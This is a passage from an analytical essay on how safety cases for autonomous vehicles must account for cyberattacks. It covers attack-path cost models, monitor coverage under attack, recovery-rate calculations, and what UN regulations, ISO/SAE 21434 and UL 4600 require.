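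To estimate the dependence, researchers would need records from many vehicles of when an attacker compromised a component and when that component failed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no such dataset exists. It would also have to be large, because 10,000 units with the probabilities above would produce only about 8 joint failures in 200 hours under independence and about 18 under strong dependence, even though 44% of the units would have been compromised. Laboratory tests are more practical. Engineers can deliberately compromise some units and compare their failure rate with that of the rest, which measures the effect of a compromise directly and removes much of the need for a copula.

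For premise 4, the two events would be the controller missing a hazard and the monitor missing the same hazard. The probability of both is at most the smaller of their separate probabilities, however dependent the events are, so a safety case can use this limit when nobody can justify assuming independence.

### The cheapest route through the car

In *An autonomous vehicle in a connected environment*, Hutzler, Klaudel and colleagues model how a compromise spreads from one component to the next. In their 2024 study, they applied a method called SCORE to the electronics of a car that steers and controls its speed under a driver's supervision. The model also covers the manufacturer's servers, the dealership and the internet. Each of its 59 software components can be working, unavailable, sending bad data or running malware.

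Experts give every step between components a difficulty score. The method adds up the scores along each route and searches for the route with the lowest total, on the assumption that the easiest attack is the most likely. For sabotage of the driver-assistance functions, the researchers assumed that an attack with a total of 80 or more was an acceptable risk.

They then added monitoring to three proxies, the programs that handle the car's outside connections. An attack on a monitored proxy triggers a fallback unless the attacker avoids detection, which adds 30 to the cost of the attack. For the two most important proxies, the fallback cuts off all communication between the car and the outside world.

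| What an attacker on the internet does | Cost without monitoring | Cost with monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Sends bad data to the brake controller through a proxy | 80 | 110 |
| Puts malware on the brake controller through the dealership | 105 | 105 |
| Triggers the fallback | No fallback | 50 |

Without monitoring, the easiest attack on the brakes is just difficult enough to meet the requirement. Monitoring adds 30 points to the difficulty of that route, but it raises the difficulty of the easiest available attack by at most 25, because the dealership route avoids the monitored proxies. (The steps listed for the dealership route add up to 100 rather than the published 105, which would reduce the maximum gain to 20.)

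Triggering the fallback costs 50, the same as the original attack on a proxy. In this car, the connection is lost but the driver is still in control. A driverless car that depends on remote staff might be stranded in traffic, so the same analysis would be relevant to premise 6, that interventions do little harm.

The study also traced an attack on perception. The attacker steals a network access key from the manufacturer (35), puts malware on a proxy (55) and falsifies the data from two sensors at once (20), for a total of 110. The car has overlapping sensors so that an attacker has to deceive more than one. But once the attacker has reached the right part of the network, deceiving two adds 20 to the total, less than either of the other steps. Separate sensors therefore provide less support for premise 4 if they send their data over the same network.

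The costs have no unit, and an attack with a cost of 110 is not half as likely as one with a cost of 55. The model also leaves out whether the car is moving. It is most useful for premise 5, to find where the designers overlooked a route to a critical component.

### Can anyone estimate how often attacks happen?

*Towards a Reconceptualisation of Cyber Risk* (2018) cites a 2008 argument by Cox that a defender's estimate of the probability of an attack is largely meaningless, because attackers respond to what they think of the defences. If attackers think that one manufacturer is very vigilant, they may attack another instead, and the estimates for both are then wrong. Estimates of the chance that an attack succeeds have the same problem, because that chance depends on how each side responds to the other.

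Statistics can also become outdated suddenly. *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (2017) points out that discovering one new vulnerability may change the threat immediately, so engineers cannot rely on past experience as they often do for safety.

Some researchers calculate probabilities anyway. *MAGIC* (2022) treats attacks on an organisation as repeated trials with a fixed chance of success, assuming that the organisation does not change its defences in response. The method calls for a new assessment after a successful attack. This is reasonable, but it makes the probability a short-term forecast, while a safety case may have to cover a car for fifteen years.

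In *Stochastic modeling of safety and security of the e-Motor, an ASIL-D device*, Popov starts from the same lack of credible data and proposes to separate the question of which malicious changes to a device would be dangerous from the question of how likely anyone is to make them. Engineers can answer the first with ordinary hazard analysis, without answering the second. This seems to me the most useful response to Cox's objection, which is convincing against estimates of attack frequency but much weaker against estimates of an attack's effects.

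None of the studies described here measured how often anyone attacks cars on the road. Bernardeschi and colleagues set the start of the attack and tried a range of sizes, Mollah and colleagues assigned their own weights, and Hutzler and colleagues used costs from experts. Established methods have the same weakness. Nguyen, Ge and colleagues (2025) write in *Graphical security modelling for Autonomous Vehicles* that the risk ratings of EVITA, a European project on vehicle security, rely heavily on expert judgement and lack a clear method for setting the values.

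Li and colleagues came closest to using real data. They fitted the growth in attack attempts to a hacking contest in which 48 teams made 161,559 attempts on driver-assistance systems in the first 56 hours. No team succeeded, so the researchers had to assume a chance of success, starting at 3 in 100,000 per attempt. At that rate, the recorded attempts should have produced about five successes, so the assumption is cautious for those teams and systems. However, a contest is weak evidence of how often criminals will attack a car in traffic, or how skilled they will be.

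### What each kind of statement can support

A safety case can use several kinds of statement about attacks, and most of them do not require a frequency.

| Kind of statement | Example | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | The car faces one attack per year | An overall accident rate, while attackers behave as assumed | Whether they will go on doing so |
| Conditional | If the monitor is disabled, crashes are 100 times as frequent | Comparing designs and setting limits on recovery time | How often anyone disables it |
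| Bounded | No undetected attack of this type shifts the car by more than half a metre | A safety margin of at least half a metre | Attacks of other types |
| Worst case | Some sequence of false data makes the platoon collide | Rejecting a claim that the platoon is safe | Whether anyone will find and use it |

Engineers can also search for worst-case attacks. *A CAD Framework for Simulation of Network Level Attack on Platoons* (2022) uses a logic solver to look for any sequence of false data that achieves the attacker's goal within a set time. Finding one such sequence refutes a general claim of safety. If an exhaustive search finds none, engineers can claim that the platoon is safe against that attacker, for that length of time and under the model's assumptions.

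A bounded statement needs a proof that covers every attack of the stated type. *Detection of Network and Sensor Cyber-Attacks in Platoons of Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles* (Keijzer and Ferrari, 2021) divides attacks on a platoon into three classes and proves properties of its detector for each. It then uses simulated examples to examine how much harm an attacker can do undetected. These examples can help in choosing a following distance, but they do not guarantee a limit on the harm, because a cleverer attack in the same class might do more.

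Security and safety engineers also use assurance levels, which grade how rigorously a product has been developed and checked. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019) lists them as an alternative to probability and notes that the two fields share no widely accepted definition of risk. A high level is a reason for confidence in how the monitor was developed and checked, but nobody can convert it into a rate of crashes per kilometre.

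Engineers can also work backwards from a conditional statement to calculate how much compromise the car could tolerate. In the earlier example, with one dangerous situation per million kilometres and a coverage of 0.99, disabling the monitor for a share f of all driving multiplies the crash rate by 1 + 99f. To keep the increase below 10%, f must stay below about 0.1%.

In a fleet of 10,000 cars, that allows an average of ten cars with disabled monitors at any time. If a malicious update disabled every monitor at once, the fleet would use up the year's allowance in about nine hours of normal operation. The manufacturer can test whether it would detect the problem and stop or repair the cars within that time. The claim still assumes that such an attack happens at most once a year and that the attacker only disables the monitors.

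## What a safety case must add when attacks are possible

The original six-premise argument assumes that nobody interferes with the car, so it has no place for a claim such as "the manufacturer would detect disabled monitors within nine hours". Security-informed safety is the practice of adding such claims to the safety case and treating deliberate attack as one of the causes of harm that the case must address. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) sets out the approach for safety systems in general, and the TIGARS project later tried parts of it on its golf cart. Guidance from NPSA, the British government's protective security authority, also titled *Security-informed safety*, calls a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it leaves security out.

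### Attack as a cause in the hazard analysis

Considering attacks changes the list of causes in a hazard analysis and the judgement of how likely each hazard is to end in a crash. The list of hazards stays mostly the same. For example, hitting a stopped car is the same hazard whether low sun or a laser hid the car.

Bloomfield and colleagues showed in 2013 how the possibility of attack changes a safety case, using a skeleton case for a device such as a smart sensor or a medical infusion pump. They divide the top claim, that the device delivers its service acceptably, into a claim about the device now and a claim about its future. The claim about the device now depends on its configuration, training and supply chain, and ultimately on the evaluation of a sample device.

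Some claims keep their wording but need different evidence. The claim that the device is configured correctly now requires evidence about who can change the configuration and who checks the changes. The claim that the supply chain delivers a device equivalent to the evaluated one is also unchanged, but it matters much more when someone might tamper with the device in transit.

The claim about the future changes most. As well as events such as component failures, it must now cover attackers who become more capable while the device's protections age, which may shorten the equipment's planned life. The safety case also needs a new claim that the system does not leak information that would help an attacker. The evidence needs protection too, because an attacker could compromise a test tool so that it fails to report a problem.

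The case must also state which attackers it covers. Bloomfield and colleagues separate resilience to threats that designers planned for from resilience to all others, including those the designers knew about but dismissed as not credible. Engineers can test a car against an attack they planned for, such as a laser attack, but for other attacks they can only limit the possible damage and prepare to recover.

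The TIGARS notes describe a seven-step process for finding the attacks that matter. Engineers describe the system and its surroundings, choose the attackers to consider, resolve conflicts between safety and security policies, and make a preliminary analysis of the architecture. They then work out specific attack scenarios, rank them by the skill required and the harm caused, and decide what further protection the system needs.

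The project applied only the preliminary analysis to its golf cart. A team examined the data flows that involved machine-learning components and considered what would happen if the data were missing or wrong, including through deliberate acts. This analysis needs no estimate of how often attacks happen, so it fits Popov's proposal to find the dangerous changes by ordinary hazard analysis first. Bloomfield and colleagues listed credible threats and recommended alarms, but did not measure how well those alarms would work.

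### One safety case or two

A manufacturer could instead write a separate security case and have the safety case refer to it wherever safety depends on nobody having tampered with the car.

*Security Assurance Cases for Road Vehicles* (Mohamad, Åström and colleagues, 2020) reports what two large Swedish vehicle makers needed from a security case, based on work with 28 participants who included security engineers, safety specialists and a company lawyer. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (Mohamad, 2021) presents CASCADE, a method that builds the argument around the assets that need protection and includes checks on the quality of the case itself. Security experts at a large manufacturer judged that CASCADE suited the company's way of working. Their judgment is evidence that companies can produce such cases, but not that the resulting cars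 are harder to attack.

A separate security case also makes sense because many security problems, such as theft or leaked personal data, do not cause crashes. A detailed security case would be useful to an attacker, so the manufacturer may want to share it with fewer people than the safety case.

The argument for combining the safety and security cases is that the two analyses affect each other. Farrell, Bradbury and colleagues, in *Security-Minded Verification of Cooperative Awareness Messages*, point out that when separate teams work in turn, a change requested by either team means both must analyse the system again, and the process may be slow to converge. Suppose the security team adds authentication to brake messages and this delays them by 50 milliseconds. A car at 30 m/s travels another 1.5 metres before it brakes, so the safety team has to revise its safe distances.

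References between the safety case and the security case can also hide a mismatch. Suppose the safety case claims that the car will stop within ten minutes if anyone alters its monitor, and cites the security case as support. The security case concludes that the risk of alteration is acceptable because few attackers have the necessary skill. Both conclusions may be reasonable, but the security case provides no evidence that the car will stop within ten minutes.

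In 2013, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed sorting issues into those that concern only security, those that concern only safety, and those that concern both. This suggests a sensible compromise in which the manufacturer keeps two documents but puts everything an attacker could use to cause a crash in one connected argument. Few existing documents explain how to structure such an argument, according to *Security Informed Safety* (2025), guidance from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club.

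### The monitor argument, claim by claim

Engineers often write a defeater as an "unless" clause. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, give an example for a small drone: the ground station will control the drone within radio range, unless somebody deliberately jams the link. They collected defeaters from published safety arguments and from their own, and sorted them into seven categories. Their taxonomy lists 18 kinds of logical fallacy but only one kind of adversarial defeater, "malicious intent". As a checklist, it would remind a reviewer to consider attacks but would not help the reviewer find them.

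For the monitor argument, the six defeaters and the claims that could answer them are:

| Original premise | Unless... | Replacement claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Engineers know how often the controller creates dangerous situations | somebody creates situations that ordinary driving does not contain | For each listed attack, engineers know the chance that it creates a dangerous situation at a stated speed and in stated traffic |
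| 2. They know the monitor's coverage | somebody altered the test data, tools or records | An independent team can reproduce the coverage figure from protected recordings |
| 3. Tested coverage holds in use | an attacker picks the situations that the monitor handles badly | Coverage stays above a stated minimum under each listed attack |
| 4. Whatever blinds the controller does not also blind the monitor | one false signal reaches both | Under each listed attack, the chance that both overlook the same hazard stays below a stated limit |
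| 5. The monitor in the car is the verified one | somebody alters it, silences it or blocks its commands | The car detects a monitor that is altered, silent or cut off from the brakes, and stops within a stated time |
| 6. Interventions do little harm | somebody triggers them on purpose | A stated limit applies to the harm that forced interventions can do, to one car and to a fleet |

The replacement claims are weaker than the originals. Half of them cover only listed attacks, and none gives an overall accident rate without an assumption about how often attackers succeed.

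### Tests with attacks injected

Tests in which engineers attack the car are the natural evidence for the claims about dangerous situations and coverage. The controller and monitor have to run together in these tests, and the safety case should report coverage under each attack separately, because an attacker can choose an attack with below-average coverage.

By the 3/r rule, if a monitor catches all 300 staged attacks of one kind, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1% of such attacks. Supporting that claim for each of 20 kinds of attack in each of five sets of driving conditions takes 30,000 tests, which is practical in a simulator but hardly on a track.

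The TIGARS experiments show why simulation alone is weak evidence. When Bloomfield and colleagues tested the golf cart in a laboratory, it often failed to detect the vehicle ahead, and its lidar missed obstacles in the camera's blind spot. Neither problem had appeared in the simulator. The laboratory setup also introduced errors of its own, because it used a picture of a car on a white panel as the vehicle, and the neural network often labelled this as a bed.

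An attack test in either setting could therefore make the monitor look better or worse than it is. One remedy is to repeat a sample of the simulated attacks, including some that the monitor easily withstood, with real sensors and compare the results.

Test results apply only to the attacks the testers performed. A test that uses a fixed laser pattern, for example, does not cover an attacker who adjusts the pattern to the monitor being tested. The testers should therefore have the monitor's software and be free to search for its weaknesses, as an attacker who buys the car could.

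To protect the coverage figure, the manufacturer can have an independent team rerun a sample of tests from the original recordings, with different tools. This would expose altered results, but not recordings altered before they were archived. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest mapping claims and evidence to the organisations responsible for them, which would show how much of the case depends on a single supplier.

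### Evidence that one attack does not blind both

A monitor that uses a different sensing principle, such as radar to check a camera, is a good start. The safety case then needs evidence from tests that expose the monitor to the same laser, printed pattern or false message as the controller, which the original track tests did not do. In the simulations of OpenPilot, the share of accidents that emergency braking prevented fell from 100% to 19% when it was also exposed to the false distance. Tests should also include malware, because two different sensors may share a network or an update server.

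Every extra sensor brings its own software and supplier. In the TIGARS overview, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend diversity but advise engineers to weigh it against the added complexity and the extra places to attack. A safety case that relies on a second sensor to reduce joint failures should therefore also account for the new ways an attacker could get into the car.

The perception template from Salay and colleagues includes an assumption where engineers can consider attacks. Its top claim holds only if all the other components operate as designed, and engineers can replace that assumption with a failure rate for a component such as the camera. They have no credible rate for a camera under attack, but they can rework the argument assuming the camera's output is false and check whether the claim still holds.

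Of the new claims, this one probably has the widest gap between the evidence the safety case needs and what researchers have measured. Few experiments have attacked several kinds of sensor at once, and even fewer have used a complete vehicle that could brake. Tests can show that a pair of sensors resists known attacks, but they cannot rule out that some other object or signal could deceive both.

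### Keeping the verified monitor in the car

The replacement for premise 5 needs evidence that the monitor has the right program and settings, that it is running, and that its commands reach the brakes.

Cryptographic signatures can protect the monitor's program and settings. The settings need their own signature, because one altered braking value is enough to make the monitor act too late. An attacker who steals a signing key can forge that key's signature, so the manufacturer could require two signatures, from organisations that check each change separately.

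A check at start-up would miss a change made in memory later, as in the Triton attack. The car therefore has to repeat the check while driving, using a component that the attacker has not already taken over. If the check runs every ten minutes and always works, an altered monitor stays in use for five minutes on average.

To show that the monitor is running properly, the car could send it data for an artificial obstacle at irregular intervals and check that it requests braking. A monitor that only sends a regular "I am running" signal would fail this test, but malware might pass by recognising the artificial data. The brakes must also ignore the monitor's request during the test, so an attacker who can trigger that state can suppress a real braking request.

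The last link, from the monitor to the brakes, needs regular tests that measure actual deceleration, but a vehicle with malware that blocks only hard braking could pass them for years.

Gohar and colleagues warn that a claim such as "system configurations have been verified for correct operation" may overlook deliberate sabotage. Experiments on vehicles so far do little to resolve this doubt, because they mostly concern false sensor data and give no detection rate or delay for an altered monitor in a moving car.

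### A stop that does not depend on the compromised part

If a check finds that the monitor has changed, some component has to stop the car. Malware in the monitor could prevent it from carrying out a stop command, which would leave the controller driving without supervision. One solution is a small third component with its own connection to the brakes and a recently stored path for bringing the car to a stop.

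A gentle stop from 30 m/s at 3 m/s² takes ten seconds and covers 150 metres, so the stored path must be at least that long. Other vehicles will move during those ten seconds. Unless the third component has a simple sensor of its own, there will be some risk of hitting them.

An attacker could also trigger this stop on purpose. The golf cart's careless design made this easy, because a single brake instruction brought it to a complete stop before it could accelerate again. Bloomfield and colleagues proposed that the cart should react only to several consecutive brake signals. But an attacker who can send one false signal can probably send five, and waiting for five at ten signals a second delays braking by about half a second, or 15 metres at motorway speed.

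The safety case therefore has to limit the harm from stops as well as their number. For a fleet, that limit may depend on how quickly remote staff can clear stranded cars. If they can handle 20 at a time and each takes 15 minutes, they clear 80 cars an hour. An attack that stops 1,000 cars would leave the last one in the road for more than 12 hours. A manufacturer could test the clearance rate with a staged exercise. The stranded robotaxis in Wuhan and San Francisco are a reason to do this before anyone relies on the stop.

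### How much faster recovery helps

Most of these measures reduce the chance that an attack succeeds or does harm. Recovery shortens successful attacks, and a simple model shows how much that matters.

Let attacks succeed at rate s per hour while the car is intact, and let the car recover at rate r per hour while it is compromised. In the long run, the share of driving time for which it is compromised is

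f = s / (s + r)

If a compromised car has ten times the normal accident rate, its average rate is 1 + 9f times normal. With the success rate that Kosari and colleagues assumed, 0.05 per hour, the results are:

| Average recovery time, in driving hours | Recovery rate per hour | Share of time compromised | Accident rate compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | 0.0001 | 99.8% | 10.0 times |
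| 24 hours | 0.042 | 54.5% | 5.9 times |
| 1 hour | 1 | 4.8% | 1.4 times |
| 6 minutes | 10 | 0.5% | 1.04 times |

Recovering within an hour removes about 95% of the extra accidents caused by attacks, even though attacks on a car that isn't already compromised succeed just as often. To keep the increase in accidents below 10%, the car would have to recover in about 13 minutes on average.

Only the ratio of the two rates matters. If a successful attack happened every 10,000 hours instead of every 20 hours, recovery within 24 driving hours would keep the accident rate within about 2% of normal. A manufacturer that can't justify an attack rate can therefore state how rare successful attacks must be for its measured recovery time to be good enough.

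Recovery can also cause harm. Suppose the car resets its monitor once an hour and drives without it for a minute each time. If the monitor's coverage is 0.99, the resets alone raise the crash rate to about 2.7 times normal, which is higher than the table's rate for hourly recovery. Resets should happen while the car is parked or a second monitor is active.

The main objection to resets is that they leave the vulnerability in place. The model assumes that the attacker needs another 20 hours on average to get back in, but an attacker who already knows the way might need six minutes. With one reset an hour, the car would then be compromised 91% of the time and have 9.2 times the normal accident rate, so the resets would achieve almost nothing.

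According to *CyRes* (Maple, Davies and colleagues, 2020), rebooting a large fleet in operation would be infeasible, and rebooting without fully understanding the attack would let malware in. Malware in a car's stored software could also survive an ordinary restart.

Under the proposed CyRes method, recovery involves more than a reset. The manufacturer detects the attack, works out how it succeeded and changes the software so that the same attack fails. It also sends out updates before any attack is known, so that attackers have to keep revising their methods, and deliberately varies the cars so that one attack does not work on all of them.

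In the model, the reset raises r and the software change lowers s. If the software change forces the attacker to start again, the 20 hours apply again and the accident rate falls to 1.4 times normal. If it also makes successful attacks a tenth as frequent, the rate falls to about 1.04 times normal.

This answers the objection in principle, but Maple and colleagues report no experiment that shows how much time an attacker would lose. They also acknowledge that updates are themselves a threat. If the differences between cars affect the controller or monitor, engineers may have to establish coverage for each version. With ten versions, for example, an attack might reach only a tenth of the fleet, but engineers might need ten sets of tests.

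A safety case should state separately how long it will take to restore a compromised car and how long it will take to prevent the same attack from working again. If the car is restored before the attack can be prevented, the manufacturer may have to keep it parked or restrict where and how fast it drives until then.

### What standards and regulations ask for

The main standards and regulations cover most parts of this argument but divide them between safety and security.

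UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to have an audited cybersecurity management system, to assess the risks to each vehicle type, and to test their protective measures before approval. It lists unsafe operation as a possible effect of an attack but does not require a safety case.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires that cyber attacks not adversely affect the system's effectiveness. Manufacturers demonstrate this by complying with Regulation 155, which covers cybersecurity. But approval under Regulation 155 does not establish what coverage the safety monitor has when a laser hides a pedestrian. Drafts of a broader UN regulation on automated driving systems call for a safety case, which would at least provide a place to report that figure.

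ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for vehicle cybersecurity, explicitly requires a cybersecurity case, separate from the safety case, which must argue that the manufacturer has achieved cybersecurity. Mohamad and colleagues found this requirement in the 2020 draft, and the standard published in 2021 kept it. The standard includes harm to people in the damage to be assessed, along with financial, operational and privacy damage, but it does not require anyone to recalculate a monitor's coverage.

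Under UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, the safety case should address security, but the security methods are left to other standards. Bloomfield and colleagues described a draft of the standard as guidance for assessing safety cases repeatedly throughout a product's life. A developer could build a combined safety and security argument within this framework. ISO/TS 5083, guidance from 2025 on designing and testing automated driving systems, also covers cybersecurity where it affects safety.

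The British code of practice PAS 11281 deals most directly with the effect of security on safety. It warns that security concerns may invalidate a design's safety assumptions, as attacks invalidate the six premises. The code makes recommendations and is not a law. Bloomfield and colleagues applied it to the golf cart, found that the developers had addressed security only in a preliminary way, and expected the industry to find the code challenging.

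The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that would make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but British law does not prescribe this form of argument.

None of these documents prescribes a single argument linking attacks on perception and the monitor to the crash rate. A manufacturer could meet the security and safety requirements separately and still have no figure for coverage under attack.

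### Reopening the case after an update or a new vulnerability

The TIGARS notes recommend reviewing the hazard analysis periodically, after an update to a safety-related component, and whenever new information about threats or vulnerabilities appears. To do this quickly, engineers need to record which software version, settings, sensor and supplier each claim depends on.

If a researcher finds a way to alter the lidar's firmware, the engineers look up every claim in the safety case that relies on that lidar. If the monitor also uses it, they must reconsider the monitor's coverage figure and the claim that the controller and monitor would not be blinded together. If only the controller uses it, the most important number in the case becomes the monitor's coverage when the controller receives false lidar data.

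The discovery of a weakness also means that the manufacturer's earlier safety claim may have been false from the start, because the weakness was there before anyone reported it. Publishing the weakness then makes an attack more likely, even though the car has not changed.

Security engineers may want to release a patch at once, while safety engineers need time to test it, because a change to the controller can alter the monitor's coverage. In the earlier example, a fleet with disabled monitors used up its yearly allowance for extra crashes in nine hours, but an untested patch could do lasting harm.

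To prepare for this conflict, the manufacturer could include restrictions in the safety case that engineers have already analysed, such as a lower top speed or no motorway driving, and apply them while engineers test the patch. The restrictions must reach the cars through a route that the attacker does not control.

Timing in the golf cart's simulator varied from run to run, so if a repeated test gave a different result after an update, Bloomfield and colleagues could not assume that the update was the cause. Engineers need to measure that variation by running the same software several times before they compare two versions.

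The car's records can also show when to reopen the safety case. Farrell and colleagues turn threats from the security analysis into formal rules and generate software that checks them against events as they happen or against stored logs. For example, an unexpectedly large number of messages may indicate an attempt to overwhelm the receiver. When a rule is violated, the engineers have a specific claim to re-examine, but the rules cover only threats that somebody has already thought of.

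Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to report on their monitoring at least once a year and to confirm that their protections still work. Its companion on software updates, Regulation 156, requires them to assess whether an update affects an approved system. Annual reports help to spot slow changes, such as an encryption method becoming easier to break, but they are too slow for a vulnerability that attackers are already using. The safety case therefore needs its own deadlines for restricting the affected cars, repairing them and showing that the revised argument holds.
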